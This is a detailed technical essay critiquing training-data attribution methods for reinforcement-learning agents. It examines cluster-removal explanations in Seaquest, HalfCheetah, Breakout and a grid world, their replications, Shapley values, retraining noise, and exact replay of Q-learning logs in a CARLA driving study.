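Removing a cluster had small effects in the grid environment. The action contrasts range from 2 to 14 per cent. They are all multiples of 1/49, so they seem to count every cell of the 7-by-7 grid, including walls and goals, where the agent never has to choose. If so, removing clusters 0 to 9 changed the action in 2, 2, 7, 5, 7, 2, 6, 1, 1 and 7 cells, respectively. The original agent's estimated reward from the start was 0.3061, and the retrained agents' estimates ranged from 0.2857 to 0.3057.

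Some of these changes mattered much more than others. The difference in value is zero in cells where the two agents agree, so dividing the average difference by the action contrast gives the average difference where they disagree, assuming both averages cover the same cells. Removing either cluster 0 or cluster 5 changed the action in two cells, so the action contrast is the same for both. The original agent valued the new actions only about 0.03 less than its own for cluster 0, which is close to a tie, but about 0.96 less for cluster 5, which is nearly the reward for reaching a goal.

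Cluster 6 received half of the attributions, cluster 3 three eighths, cluster 4 one eighth and the other clusters none. Deshmukh and colleagues comment that the few clusters with information about reaching goals and avoiding lava had the most effect on the agent. Their cluster labels only partly fit this. Cluster 3, "mid-grid journey to goal", received attributions, and removing it lowered the estimated reward most. But cluster 9, "falling into lava", received none, although removing it changed the action in seven cells, as many as any other removal. Cluster 5, with its two harmful changes, also received none.

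The shares also rest on very few decisions. They are multiples of one eighth, which suggests a sample of eight states or a multiple of eight. If the action distance only measures whether two actions differ, cluster 3 can be selected only in the five cells where removing it changes the action. A sample of sixteen would need six such cells, so under that assumption the sample must have been eight.

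### A cluster for every decision

The rule always returns a cluster, even if no removal changes the action. In that case every action distance is zero, so all the clusters tie for the largest, and the third step picks the one with the smallest data distance. On the grid that would be cluster 6, with a data distance of 0.0005.

This must happen in at least 9 of the 49 cells, because the numbers of cells changed by the ten removals add up to 40, and some cells may be counted twice. In each of these cells, the method would attribute the action to cluster 6, even though the retrained agent takes the same action without it. The method also chooses cluster 6 wherever removing it does change the action, because no other cluster has a smaller data distance. The published table therefore doesn't show whether the four attributions to cluster 6 reflect real effects or are defaults from cells where no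 removal changes the action.

A result of "no cluster" would be more informative. It could mean that many runs support the action, as with the move right in the three-run data set, or that the action depends more on the starting values than on any recording. This result would be easy to add for discrete actions, since the program could return it when the largest distance is zero. With continuous actions, two separately trained agents will almost never agree exactly, so the program would need a threshold, which researchers could set from the differences among agents trained on identical data.

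### What the Seaquest table shows

The next table gives Deshmukh and colleagues' Seaquest results, rearranged so that the data distance increases from top to bottom.

| Cluster removed | Estimated reward from the start | Actions changed | Data distance | Share of attributions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 87.3 | 92.5% | 0.20 | 31.5% |
| 7 | 89.2 | 92.5% | 0.31 | 25.8% |
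| 0 | 50.9 | 92.5% | 0.48 | 11.3% |
| 4 | 58.2 | 89.9% | 0.55 | 9.7% |
| 6 | 70.9 | 92.4% | 0.70 | 9.7% |
| 3 | 3.0 | 94.0% | 0.90 | 3.2% |
| 1 | 57.6 | 89.8% | 0.95 | 4.8% |
| 2 | 66.7 | 92.3% | 1.00 | 4.0% |

Removing any one of the eight groups and retraining changed about 90 per cent of the agent's actions. Seaquest has 18 possible actions, so an agent that chose actions at random would disagree with the original in 94.4 per cent of states on average. By this measure, the retrained agents were only slightly more similar to the original than a random agent would be. It is hard to believe that each group was separately responsible for nearly all of the agent's decisions.

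More likely, many actions have similar values in most states, so small differences in training can change which one ranks highest. The original agent's value estimates support this. By those estimates, the retrained agents' actions differed in value from its own by an average of 1.6 to 1.9 points, compared with the 86 points it expected from the start of a run. The paper reports no comparison with agents retrained on the full data, so the effect of the missing data remains unknown.

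Because the action contrasts are so close together, the attributions mostly follow the data distance. Clusters 5 and 7 have the smallest distances and together received 57 per cent of the attributions. The rank correlation between distance and share of attributions is −0.92. Cluster 3 received the fewest attributions, even though removing it changed the most actions, produced the largest average difference in value and cut the estimated reward from 86 to 3. If removal is supposed to reveal what the agent depends on, cluster 3 is the obvious candidate, unless retraining without it failed.

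Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's reward estimate matches or exceeds those of the retrained agents in all three tasks, and take this as a sign that removing a cluster deprives the agent of important behaviour. This comparison is correct only on the grid. In Seaquest, two retrained agents had higher estimates than the original (87.3 and 89.2 against 86.0). They were trained without clusters 5 and 7, the two that received the most attributions. In HalfCheetah, three retrained agents had higher estimates than the original (133.5, 135.7 and 138.8 against 131.5).

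A higher estimate does not necessarily mean better play, because it is the agent's prediction, not its actual score in the game. Cluster 5 consists of pieces in which the submarine explodes after hitting an enemy, and an agent trained on fewer of these explosions may predict fewer. This explanation does not readily apply to cluster 7, which shows the submarine fighting at the surface. In either case, the estimates do not show that the agent most needed the clusters cited most often.

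Deshmukh and colleagues also cite the average differences in value as support. They write that these are highly correlated with the action contrasts in Seaquest and HalfCheetah, so the retrained agents whose actions differ most from the original agent's usually choose actions to which the original agent assigns low value. The correlation is 0.99 in HalfCheetah but only 0.45 in Seaquest, where it comes entirely from cluster 3. Across the other seven Seaquest clusters, the correlation is −0.58.

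Even a strong correlation would be weak support for an explanation, because an agent that always takes its highest-valued action must rate every other action as no better, whether or not the explanation is right. In SAC, though, a separate network chooses the action, so the original agent could sometimes rate the retrained agent's choice above its own. The measure uses absolute differences, so it would not reveal this.

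### A check on the action distance

We can use the Seaquest figures to test whether the method used the obvious distance between discrete actions, which is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. The calculation below uses the published table but is not in the paper.

Cluster 5 has the smallest data distance, so it is chosen whenever it ties for the highest action distance. If removing it changes the action, its action distance is 1, the highest possible, and the action is attributed to it. The same happens if no removal changes the action, because all the clusters then tie. Removing cluster 5 changed 92.5 per cent of actions, so it should have received at least 92.5 per cent of the attributions, but it received 31.5 per cent.

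Chance cannot account for the gap. The shares are all multiples of 1/124, which suggests 124 decisions. If those 124 states were typical of the ones used for the action contrast, cluster 5 should have received at least about 115 of the decisions, but it received 39. For the obvious distance to be right, removing cluster 5 would have to make no difference in 85 of the 124 states, although it makes no difference in only about 7 per cent of states overall.

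So the method probably used some other distance. It might have subtracted the code numbers of the actions, which would make some pairs of actions further apart than others for no good reason, or it might have compared the probabilities that the agents gave to each action. The steady fall in the shares fits a measure that still produces many ties. If each removal reached the largest distance in about 31 per cent of states, independently of the others, and the smallest data distance broke the ties, the first four shares would be about 31, 22, 15 and 10 per cent. The reported ones are 31, 26, 11 and 10. The fit is rough, but the calculation shows how ties alone could give the clusters very unequal shares even if every removal had the same effect on the agent.

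On the grid, the same check does not rule out the obvious distance, because a sample of eight suitable states could produce all the reported shares.

### A second algorithm and a second game

Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the Seaquest experiment with Discrete BCQ, an algorithm made for fixed data. It limits the agent to actions likely to occur in the recordings. Clusters 5 and 7 again received the most attributions, at 32 and 24 per cent. They conclude that certain behaviours play a similar role whichever algorithm trains the agent, and that their method is reliable across algorithms.

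The data distance offers a simpler explanation. It depends only on the recordings and the encoder, so it is the same for both algorithms. If it largely determines the shares under SAC, the shares under BCQ should be similar even if the two agents learned from the data in different ways.

The action contrasts in the BCQ table cannot help to decide the matter, because all eight match those in the SAC table to four decimal places. Two algorithms are unlikely to produce the same eight figures independently, especially when their value estimates differ so much (86.0 for the original agent under SAC and 1.4 under BCQ). The most likely cause is a copying error, in which case the true contrasts for the BCQ agents are unknown.

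The results for Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, follow the same pattern as those for Seaquest. Deshmukh and colleagues trained the Breakout agents with BCQ and found 11 clusters. The retrained agents chose a different action from the original agent in 67 to 76 per cent of states, and in 73 per cent on average. Breakout has four actions, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues note, so an agent choosing at random would differ in 75 per cent. Two retrained agents again had higher reward estimates than the original.

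Cluster 3, labelled "depletion of life", received 31 per cent of the Breakout attributions, and cluster 2, "corner shot from the right", received 26 per cent. Deshmukh and colleagues find this insightful because losing a life can end the game and corner shots help to dig a tunnel behind the bricks, a well-known strategy. These two clusters had the smallest data distances, and the four clusters with the smallest distances received 36 of what appear to be 42 attributions. Cluster 3, which received the most, had the lowest action contrast. Losing a life and digging a tunnel may well be important in Breakout, but the method would probably have chosen these clusters most often whatever they contained.

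### When actions are continuous

In HalfCheetah the attributions do not follow the data distance in this way. Cluster 4 has the largest distance and received 10 per cent of the attributions, while cluster 1, with a distance a twenty-fifth as large, received 2 per cent. This is probably because torques are continuous, so two retrained agents will almost never differ from the original by exactly the same amount. The second step therefore nearly always leaves only one cluster to choose from in the third step.

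The attributions should then reflect the effects of removal more directly, and to some extent they do. Removing cluster 9 caused the largest average change in torques and the largest fall in estimated reward, from 131.5 to 83.6, and the cluster received the second-highest share of attributions, 16 per cent. But cluster 7 received the highest share, 20 per cent, and removing it caused the second-smallest average change of the ten. An average can hide large changes in a minority of states, so cluster 7's high share may be compatible with its small average change.

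Because there are no ties, the size of a cluster also has practically no influence on the explanation. The method selects a cluster of thousands of fragments over a cluster of ten if removing it changes the torques slightly more, even though the original aim was to find the smallest set of trajectories.

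## Repeated experiments and the limits of removal as a test

Two groups repeated Deshmukh and colleagues' experiments and published their results in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Feng and colleagues judged the method effective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked four of the original claims separately and could confirm them only in part.

Both groups had the original code only for the grid and had to write their own for the other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also lacked the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, so they could not have matched the original runs exactly. They used five environments: the grid, Seaquest, HalfCheetah, Breakout and Q*Bert, an arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of cubes. These were their verdicts.

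| Original claim | Result of the repeat |
|---|---|
| Removing trajectories lowers the agent's estimated reward from the start | Mixed: failed on HalfCheetah and Q*Bert |
| Clusters contain recognisable behaviours | Confirmed on the grid, but not on Seaquest or HalfCheetah |
| Distant trajectories influence decisions | Reproduced, though the original evidence was weak |
| People correctly identify the trajectories behind a decision | Not fully supported |

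On HalfCheetah, seven of the ten retrained agents had a higher estimated reward than the original agent, whereas Deshmukh and colleagues had found three. Both results are compatible with removal having no effect. If the eleven agents differed only by chance, the original would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The probability of three or fewer agents ranking above it would be 4/11, and the probability of seven or more would be the same. The ten comparisons all use the same original agent, so an unusually high or low estimate for that agent affects them all.

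In Seaquest, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found one recognisable behaviour out of three. This has little bearing on faithfulness, because a cluster with no recognisable behaviour may still strongly affect the agent.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Feng and colleagues judged the method as a whole, using the grid, Seaquest and HalfCheetah but not Q*Bert. They also ranked the trajectories within a cluster, tried another way of clustering and enlarged the human study. Abdel Sadek and colleagues judged each claim separately, so a failure in one environment counted against the claim even if the method ran as described. Both groups used HalfCheetah, but separately written code and different random choices could easily lead to different results there.

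A method can also give repeatable explanations that are wrong. The original Seaquest attributions mostly followed the data distance, so anyone using the same recordings and a similar encoder would tend to get similar attributions, whatever the agent had learned from.

### Attributions to clusters that changed nothing

In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Seaquest results, clusters 2, 4 and 7 have an action contrast of zero, meaning that the agents retrained without them took the same action as the original agent in every state measured. Yet these clusters received about 35 per cent of the attributions. Another 60 per cent went to cluster 5, whose removal changed 12.5 per cent of actions. If the attributions and the contrasts cover the same states, at most 12.5 of those 60 percentage points can come from states where removing cluster 5 changed the action. At least 82.5 per cent of the attributions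 would then go to a cluster whose removal left the action unchanged.

When no removal changes the action, the method defaults to the same cluster every time. This default accounts for some of these results, but it could explain only either the excess for cluster 5 or the attributions to one of the other three clusters.

The contrasts and the attributions may come from different states. A contrast of 12.5 per cent is one state in eight. If the researchers measured only eight states, they could easily have missed a real effect. A removal that changes the action in 10 per cent of all states would have a 43 per cent chance of changing none of the actions in eight randomly chosen states.

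The program may also have compared something finer than the chosen actions, such as the probability each agent gave to every action. Two agents can both choose "left" while giving it different probabilities. A decision could then be attributed to a cluster because removing the cluster made the action less probable, even if the agent trained without it still chose the same action. That would be a real effect, but a user who reads "the agent moved left because of these recordings" would probably think the agent would have moved elsewhere without them.

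The tables may also contain simple mistakes. In the Q*Bert and Breakout results, 93 and 100 per cent of the attributions, respectively, go to clusters with zero contrast, but the figures would fit other rows of the same tables, which suggests that the rows are mislabelled. The Seaquest table might contain a similar mistake.

The contrasts in the repeat are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Deshmukh and colleagues found that removing any one of their eight Seaquest clusters changed at least 89 per cent of the agent's actions. In the repeat, removing any one of three clusters changed none. Clusters with the same number in the two studies need not contain the same recordings, but such a large difference probably comes from the agents. If many actions are nearly tied for an agent, almost any retraining will change most of its choices. Retraining may change none if the agent has learned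 to take the same action nearly everywhere. In both cases the contrast would reflect the agent's training more than the recordings removed.

### A tie at (1,1), and the distant trajectories

The four-way tie that Abdel Sadek and colleagues found at (1,1) after retraining means the agent had lost the information that made moving right attractive, but had not come to prefer another direction. If the program breaks ties at random, agents trained without the cluster will still move right a quarter of the time, whereas they would never do so if removal had reversed the preference.

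The tie also weakens this case as evidence for the influence of distant trajectories. In the three-run example, retraining without the direct run and the lava run produced the same four-way tie, because the remaining run never passed through (1,1). Removing the cluster of eight trajectories in the repeat could have caused a tie in the same way if the cluster held every recorded step out of (1,1). In that case, removing only the runs with those steps would have had the same effect, and the distant trajectories in the cluster may have contributed nothing.

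Abdel Sadek and colleagues thought the original evidence for the distance claim was weak, but their own measurements on the larger grid are inconclusive. An arbitrary selection of runs could give similar distances. The measurements also cover every member of the attributed cluster, so they show that the method attributes decisions to clusters with many distant members, but not that each of those members had an effect.

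Distant trajectories can influence a decision, as the goal run does in the two-run example. To test whether they did in a particular case, researchers could split the attributed cluster into runs that pass near the state and runs that do not, then retrain without each group in turn. If removing only the distant runs changes the agent's preference, those runs mattered. If the preference stays the same, the near runs may have been enough, though the distant runs could still have substituted for something else in the data.

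### When either of two clusters would be enough

Clusters can duplicate each other's influence, as the three runs did. Suppose cluster A or cluster B alone is enough to make the agent move right, but the agent does not move right if both are removed. Removing only one changes nothing, so each result, taken separately, suggests that the agent did not learn the move from the removed cluster.

The Shapley value divides the credit differently. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to share the proceeds of a joint project among its contributors. For training data, a cluster's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that cluster is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the clusters one at a time. Let v be 1 if an agent trained on a set of clusters moves right and 0 if it does not. Two clusters can be added in two orders.

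- If A arrives first, it raises v from 0 to 1, and B then adds nothing.
- If B arrives first, it raises v from 0 to 1, and A then adds nothing.

A therefore receives (1 + 0)/2 = 1/2, and B receives (0 + 1)/2 = 1/2. The shares add up to 1, which is the whole difference between training on both clusters and training on neither.

The result is less even for the three-run data set. Let v be 1 if the agent values moving right above every other move, and 0 otherwise, including ties. The direct run alone is enough to make v equal 1, but the lava run and the goal run are enough only together.

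| Order in which the runs arrive | Run that raises v from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Direct, lava, goal | Direct |
| Direct, goal, lava | Direct |
| Lava, direct, goal | Direct |
| Goal, direct, lava | Direct |
| Lava, goal, direct | Goal |
| Goal, lava, direct | Lava |

The direct run receives two thirds, and the other two runs receive one sixth each. Removing one run at a time gives all three a score of zero. The shares also depend on what v measures. If v is the value of moving right, the shares are 0.55 for the direct run, 0.15 for the goal run and 0.10 for the lava run, which add up to the agent's value of 0.8.

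These shares do not show what would have happened to this agent without a given run. The agent would still have moved right without the direct run, but a Shapley value of two thirds could easily lead a reader to think otherwise. The Shapley value averages over many data sets, most of which nobody would have used for training. It is useful for dividing credit among recordings, but removal is better suited to finding out what the agent needed.

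An exact calculation would also require training many more agents. The eight Seaquest clusters have 256 possible combinations, so it would take 255 agents, one for each combination except the empty one, compared with nine for the original method. Ten clusters would have 1,024 combinations. Researchers can train fewer agents by sampling some of the orders, but training noise then adds to the sampling error.

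Training one agent on each cluster alone takes less computation and also checks for redundancy. If the agent trained on A and the agent trained on B both choose the action, either cluster is sufficient, so neither is necessary. This check would find the pair above with two extra agents, but would miss the joint role of the lava run and the goal run. Removing clusters in pairs would take 28 extra agents for Seaquest and would miss any action that three clusters each support.

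A cluster can have a zero contrast because the agent learned nothing from it, or because what the agent learned was also in other clusters. Either explanation could apply to clusters 2, 4 and 7 in the Seaquest repeat. Large collections of recordings from similar players probably contain a lot of this redundancy.

### Separating removal from retraining

An agent retrained without a cluster differs from the original for two reasons, the missing data and the random choices made in training. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much each contributes for image and text models. They trained models on many random subsets of the same size, several times per subset, and split each result into two parts:

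f(S, ξ) = F(S) + ε(S, ξ)

Here S is the subset and ξ is the random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. F(S) is the average result over many training runs on S, and ε is the deviation of one run from that average. λ is the variance of ε divided by the variance of F(S). At λ = 1, random choices change the result as much as changing the subset does.

The median ratio was 3.43 for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for a language model trained on QNLI to decide whether a sentence answers a question, and 0.39 for a language model trained to predict text from WikiText-2.

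Noise of this size limits how well even a perfect explanation can score in a test. If a method predicts F(S) exactly and researchers check it against the average of R trainings per subset, Vary and colleagues' formula gives a correlation of only 1/√(1 + λ/R). The next table applies the formula to their three ratios.

| Training data | λ | Share of variance due to the data | Best correlation, one training per subset | Best correlation, five trainings |
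|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 23% | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| QNLI | 0.19 | 84% | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 72% | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Deshmukh and colleagues retrained only once per cluster, so noise alone could make a method look poor. It could also make a wrong explanation look right, because the agent retrained without the named cluster may have changed its action by chance. These ratios do not carry over to Seaquest or HalfCheetah, and they vary so much among the three tasks that researchers would have to measure the noise for each kind of agent. Offline agents may well be noisier than classifiers, since their updates use their own earlier estimates and can amplify a small difference.

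Vary and colleagues train at least twice on each subset, estimate the noise from the differences between trainings on the same data, and subtract its contribution from the total variance. Two trainings per subset gave reasonably accurate results. For Seaquest, this would mean training 18 agents instead of the original nine, with two on the full data and two on each of the eight reduced data sets. A variance estimated from eight clusters would be rough, but it could show whether contrasts of 90 per cent were related to the missing recordings.

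Small removals need far more repetition. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test that removes one training sequence at a time from a set of 1,024 and retrains a small language model. The test trains 51 models for each of 50 random seeds, one on the full data and 50 that each lack a different sequence, for a total of 2,550 models. The removed sequences are chosen at random before any attribution method ranks them, so the test also covers examples that a method ranks as unimportant.

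Even 50 seeds leave some uncertainty. If σ is the standard deviation between trainings on the same data, the average difference across 50 pairs of independently trained models has a standard error of σ√(2/50), or 0.2σ, so a much smaller effect would be hard to detect. *LoRIF* reduces this error by pairing the models. Within each seed, all 51 models start with the same weights and use the same order and grouping of the data, so much of the random variation cancels out within a pair. If paired results had a correlation of 0.75, the standard error would fall to 0.1σ.

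Deshmukh and colleagues partly paired their agents by giving them the same starting weights and settings. But the pairing is incomplete unless the program also draws the remaining recordings in the same order for each agent.

### Explaining one agent or the training that produced it

A user usually wants to know why one particular agent, produced by one training run, acted as it did, whereas an average over seeds describes what training on these data tends to produce. Rege recommends deciding what quantity one wants before choosing how to estimate it, and here the two quantities can differ a good deal. Suppose agents trained on the full Seaquest data turn left in a given state in only 6 of 20 runs, and the user's agent is one of those 6. Its choice then depended partly on its random seed, so no list of recordings would fully explain it.

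Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, propose explaining the whole range of possible results. Each data set produces a distribution of trained models, and the influence of an example is the difference between the distributions with and without it. One can measure that difference by, for example, the change in the average, the change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions.

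These measures can disagree about which example matters most. In a small regression task, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one point shifted the average prediction most. Removing a different point shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more between training runs. By the Wasserstein distance, this second point was the most influential.

Something similar might explain the oddest figure in the original Seaquest results. When the agent was retrained without cluster 3, its estimated reward from the start fell from 86 to 3. A single retraining cannot show whether this drop is typical. Perhaps all agents trained without that cluster give estimates near zero, or perhaps most give estimates of about 80 and an occasional one fails to learn. In the second case, the cluster makes training more reliable but is not the source of most of what the agent learns.

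When Mlodozeniec and colleagues removed individual examples, they found correlations near zero in single training runs and a signal only in averages over many runs. Retraining once without a given trajectory would probably be just as uninformative in a large data set, unless that trajectory was the only one of its kind.

### Random removals of the same size

Comparing a removal with reruns on the full data shows whether losing the cluster had an effect beyond the variation caused by retraining. It does not show whether the cluster's content mattered, because an agent may get worse just from having less data. To check for this, researchers can also remove random sets of recordings as large as the cluster and compare the results.

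In an invented example, two Seaquest agents trained on the full data differ in 60 per cent of states. An agent trained without the "filling in oxygen" cluster differs from the original in 92 per cent, and agents trained without equally large random selections differ from it in 91 per cent. Removing data clearly had an effect, but removing the oxygen recordings had hardly more effect than removing random ones. If the agents trained without random selections differed in only 65 per cent of states, there would be good reason to think that the oxygen recordings mattered.

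More random removals make the comparison more convincing. If a cluster is no more important than a random selection, removing it has a 1 in 20 chance of producing a larger effect than any of 19 random removals. Across eight such clusters, there is a 34 per cent chance that at least one does so, if the comparisons are independent. Giving each of the eight its own 19 random removals would require training 152 extra agents, although clusters of similar size could share them.

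The random selections should also resemble the cluster in other ways, such as total reward. Removing a cluster of long, successful runs might have a large effect because it contains most of the rewards, and a random selection with the same number of recordings would contain fewer. Matching the total reward would help show whether the specific behaviour in the cluster mattered.

### How the grouping shapes the answer

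Even with no training noise, the explanation can depend on how the clustering algorithm groups the runs. The three-run data set can illustrate this because its table of values converges to the same numbers every time. For example, the algorithm might put two of the runs together and leave the third by itself.

| Clusters | Removal that changes the move right at (1,1) | Resulting explanation |
|---|---|---|
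| Direct and goal; lava | Direct and goal | Direct run and goal run |
| Direct and lava; goal | Direct and lava, if the tie goes to another move | Direct run and lava run |
| Lava and goal; direct | None | Whichever cluster's removal changes the data least |

The agent, its data and its decision are the same in each row, but the explanation differs. Under one grouping, the explanation attributes the decision to the goal run and leaves out the lava run, and under another it does the reverse. Under the third, no removal changes the action, so the method uses the default. If each run had its own cluster, no removal would change the action either.

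Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared X-means with DBSCAN, an algorithm that joins points with enough close neighbours into clusters and leaves isolated points outside them. The difference could matter a good deal for attribution, because removing a run that has no substitute in the data is more likely to affect the agent than removing most others. If the program removes only the clusters that DBSCAN finds, it never tests such a run. X-means puts every run in some cluster, but it may group an unusual run with runs that had no effect, and the whole cluster will then be credited with the effect of that one run.

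Shapley values depend on the grouping too. Suppose that cluster A in the earlier example splits into two halves, each still sufficient to make the agent move right. The three clusters are now interchangeable, so each gets one third of the credit. The recordings in A now get two thirds in total instead of one half, although the data are the same.

Researchers could repeat the attribution with several clusterings and report the runs that keep appearing in the explanations. In the table above, the direct run is part of the explanation for both clusterings in which a removal can change the action. A run that appears under only one clustering would deserve less confidence, at least until someone had removed it on its own.

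Smaller clusters would make an explanation more specific, but removing one would have a smaller effect that is harder to distinguish from noise, and the remaining data would be more likely to contain a substitute for what was removed. An average Seaquest cluster contains about 3,000 fragments, so removing the cluster is more likely to change the agent measurably, but most of the fragments credited with the change may have contributed nothing.

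## Exact replay of a training log

If an agent keeps its action values in a table, researchers can avoid the noise of retraining by logging every update made during training. They can then replay the log in its original order, omitting some updates, and compare the new table with the original. The replay involves no randomness, so any difference between the tables comes from the omitted updates.

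Irfan, Khatim and Arief (2026) used this method in *D'BEAST* to explain a simulated car's decisions. They asked whether those decisions depended on the car's *bad experiences*, the recorded steps in which something went wrong, such as the car leaving the road. They also separated the effect of these events from the effect of the penalties the designers attached to them.

### How replay works

Each entry in the log holds a state, an action, a reward, the next state, whether the run ended there, and the learning rate for that update. In D'BEAST, the learning rate for the nth update of an action in a given state is n^(−0.6), which gives 1, 0.66, 0.52 and so on. The first update therefore replaces the starting value, and each later update carries less weight.

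Replay starts with the table the agent had before training and applies the Q-learning update to each log entry in turn. The recorded steps and learning rates stay fixed, but the value of the next state comes from the replayed table, so omitting an entry can also affect the values of earlier states. Replaying every entry reproduces the trained table exactly. Irfan and colleagues compare this full replay with *SKIP*, which omits the bad experiences, and *NEUTRALIZE*, which keeps them but removes their penalties.

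In an invented example, a car at a junction can brake, which is worth 8, or drive straight. The log contains three attempts at driving straight, each of which ended the run. The first and third earned 10. In the second, the car left the road, earned nothing and received a penalty of 20. The table shows how the value of driving straight changes with each update.

| Update | Learning rate | Full replay | SKIP | NEUTRALIZE |
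|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Second attempt (leaves the road) | 0.66 | −9.8 | 10 (no update) | 3.4 |
| Third attempt | 0.52 | 0.4 | 10 | 6.8 |
| *Final margin in favour of braking* | | 7.6 | −2 | 1.2 |

The trained agent brakes, but it would drive straight without the second attempt. If the attempt had happened without the penalty, the agent would still brake, because a single reward of zero is enough to make the value of driving straight lower than that of braking. The choice therefore depends on whether the attempt happened, and the penalty only increases the difference in value.

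*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proves that Q-learning converges, and the proof also shows how much each recorded step contributes to the learned values. Watkins and Dayan imagine the steps written on a deck of cards, with the latest on top and the starting values at the bottom. To value an action in some state, a player goes down the deck to the first card with that state and action, then flips a coin whose chance of heads is the card's learning rate. If the coin lands heads, the player collects the card's reward and continues from its next state, using only the cards below. If it lands tails, the player looks for the next matching card. The highest expected discounted total reward in this game is exactly the action's value in the Q-learning table.

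The chance of stopping at a card is therefore the weight of that step. In the example, the weights are 0.52 for the third attempt, 0.66 × 0.48 = 0.32 for the second and 0.16 for the first. The penalty of 20 lowers the value of driving straight by 0.32 × 20 = 6.4, from 6.8 to 0.4 in the table. When runs continue after the step, an edit can also change which action is best in later states, so one has to recompute the table instead of using the weights alone.

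Replay is exact only for the edited log. If SKIP omits an action's first update, the second update still uses its recorded learning rate of 0.66, so about a third of the starting value remains. A newly trained agent would treat the second update as the first and overwrite the starting value completely.

Irfan and colleagues first tried the method on six small standard problems. In one, an agent walks along a cliff and returns to the start if it falls off. SKIP left the value of stepping off the cliff at its initial 0, compared with −109.17 under full replay, and the agent kept falling until time ran out. The NEUTRALIZE agent still moved up, away from the edge. In another problem, an agent crosses a frozen lake with holes that end the run but carry no penalty. NEUTRALIZE therefore changed nothing, but SKIP changed the agent's action in one state and lowered its success rate from 11.0 to 7.5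 per cent, which shows that an event can influence an agent even when it carries no penalty.

### The driving experiment

The main experiment used the driving simulator CARLA. The full task was a 232-metre loop with four right turns, a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who usually crossed the road. Every 0.2 seconds, the agent chose one of nine combinations of steering and pedals. It earned one point per metre of progress and 50 for reaching the goal, and lost 0.1 points per decision. If it left the road, the run ended and it lost 100 points. Most of the bad experiences were minor hazards, such as touching the edge of the lane, which carried a one-point penalty and did not end the run.

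Training had six stages, each starting with the table from the previous stage. The agent learned partly from its own driving and partly from a rule-based teacher. Irfan and colleagues edited the log of one stage at a time, so the effects of earlier stages remained in the starting table. For the full task, they edited only the last 1,200 episodes. They then tested each agent from 40 starting positions not used in training.

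| Stage | Bad experiences, share of updates | Goals: trained agent | Goals: SKIP | Goals: NEUTRALIZE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 19% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Turn | 25% | 38 | 40 | 40 |
| Loop | 20% | 40 | 27 | 9 |
| Parked vehicle | 32% | 38 | 39 | 38 |
| Pedestrian | 14% | 34 | 32 | 10 |
| Full task | 22% | 33 | 0 | 0 |

On the full task, the trained agent reached the goal from 33 of the 40 starts, and the other two agents never reached it. But the edits made almost no difference in three of the six stages, so the agent did not depend on its bad experiences throughout the task.

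In the loop and pedestrian stages, removing only the penalties did more harm than removing the experiences altogether. Irfan and colleagues suggest that the penalties deter the agent from actions such as driving fast past a pedestrian. Without the penalties, these actions still earn points for progress, so the agent may come to prefer them. In one run, the trained agent stopped for the pedestrian, while the NEUTRALIZE agent hit the pedestrian.

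A step with a bad outcome can therefore be good for the agent. In *Which Experiences Are Influential for RL Agents?*, Hiraoka, Wang and colleagues (2024) improved agents by deleting the effects of harmful experiences, but the sign of a reward does not show which experiences are harmful.

Irfan and colleagues did not compare their edits with equally large edits to ordinary experiences, so some of the effect may come from the number of updates they edited. NEUTRALIZE keeps every step, so a shortage of data cannot explain its failures, but changing 75,614 rewards of any kind might do damage. The effect also did not grow with the share of edited updates, which was highest in the parked-vehicle stage, where almost nothing changed, and lowest in the pedestrian stage, where removing the penalties cut the number of goals from 34 to 10.

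They also trained each stage only once. Replay keeps retraining noise out of the comparison, but the original table still came from one training run. Testing that table from 40 starting positions cannot show whether an agent from another run would depend on its bad experiences in the same way.

### The road departure in episode 435

To explain a single decision, Irfan and colleagues choose a start from which the trained agent reaches the goal but SKIP or NEUTRALIZE does not. Among the failing agent's last ten decisions, they find the latest one where the trained agent would have acted differently, and they use the failing agent's action there as the foil. They then search for the smallest group of bad experiences whose removal changes the trained agent's choice. If the failing agent was NEUTRALIZE, they remove only the penalties.

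Replaying a table takes little computation, so the search can test many groups. Deshmukh and colleagues originally aimed to find the smallest set that changes a decision, and this search comes closer to that than retraining by cluster does. But it covers only bad experiences in the state itself and in the states the two actions lead to, so a smaller group could exist elsewhere in the log.

In one case, the trained agent approaches a junction, steers left and brakes. The foil is to go straight and accelerate, which SKIP did before leaving the road. The explanation is one recorded step from training episode 435, in which going straight and accelerating from this state took the car off the road, and the value of that action fell from 41.65 to 32.53.

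| Treatment of the step from episode 435 | Margin in favour of left and brake | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6.14 | Left and brake |
| Kept without its penalty | 0.48 | Left and brake |
| Removed | −1.49 | Straight and accelerate |

The step shifts the margin by 6.14 + 1.49 = 7.63 points. Keeping the step without its penalty accounts for 0.48 + 1.49 = 1.97 of these, and the penalty adds the other 5.66. The step has an effect even without the penalty because it ended the run. The agent had expected about 40 more points from going straight, but this time it received only the small reward for one step of progress.

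The penalty therefore accounts for about three quarters of the shift, but the agent would still brake without it. Either fact alone would mislead a developer who asked whether the agent brakes because of the penalty.

The step from episode 435 also accounts for only a small part of what the agent learned about going straight. If the penalty of 100 affected the margin only through the value of going straight, its effect of 5.66 implies that it had a weight of less than 6 per cent in that value. The rest came from other attempts and perhaps the starting table. The departure changed the decision, but a reader could easily mistake it for the agent's only evidence.

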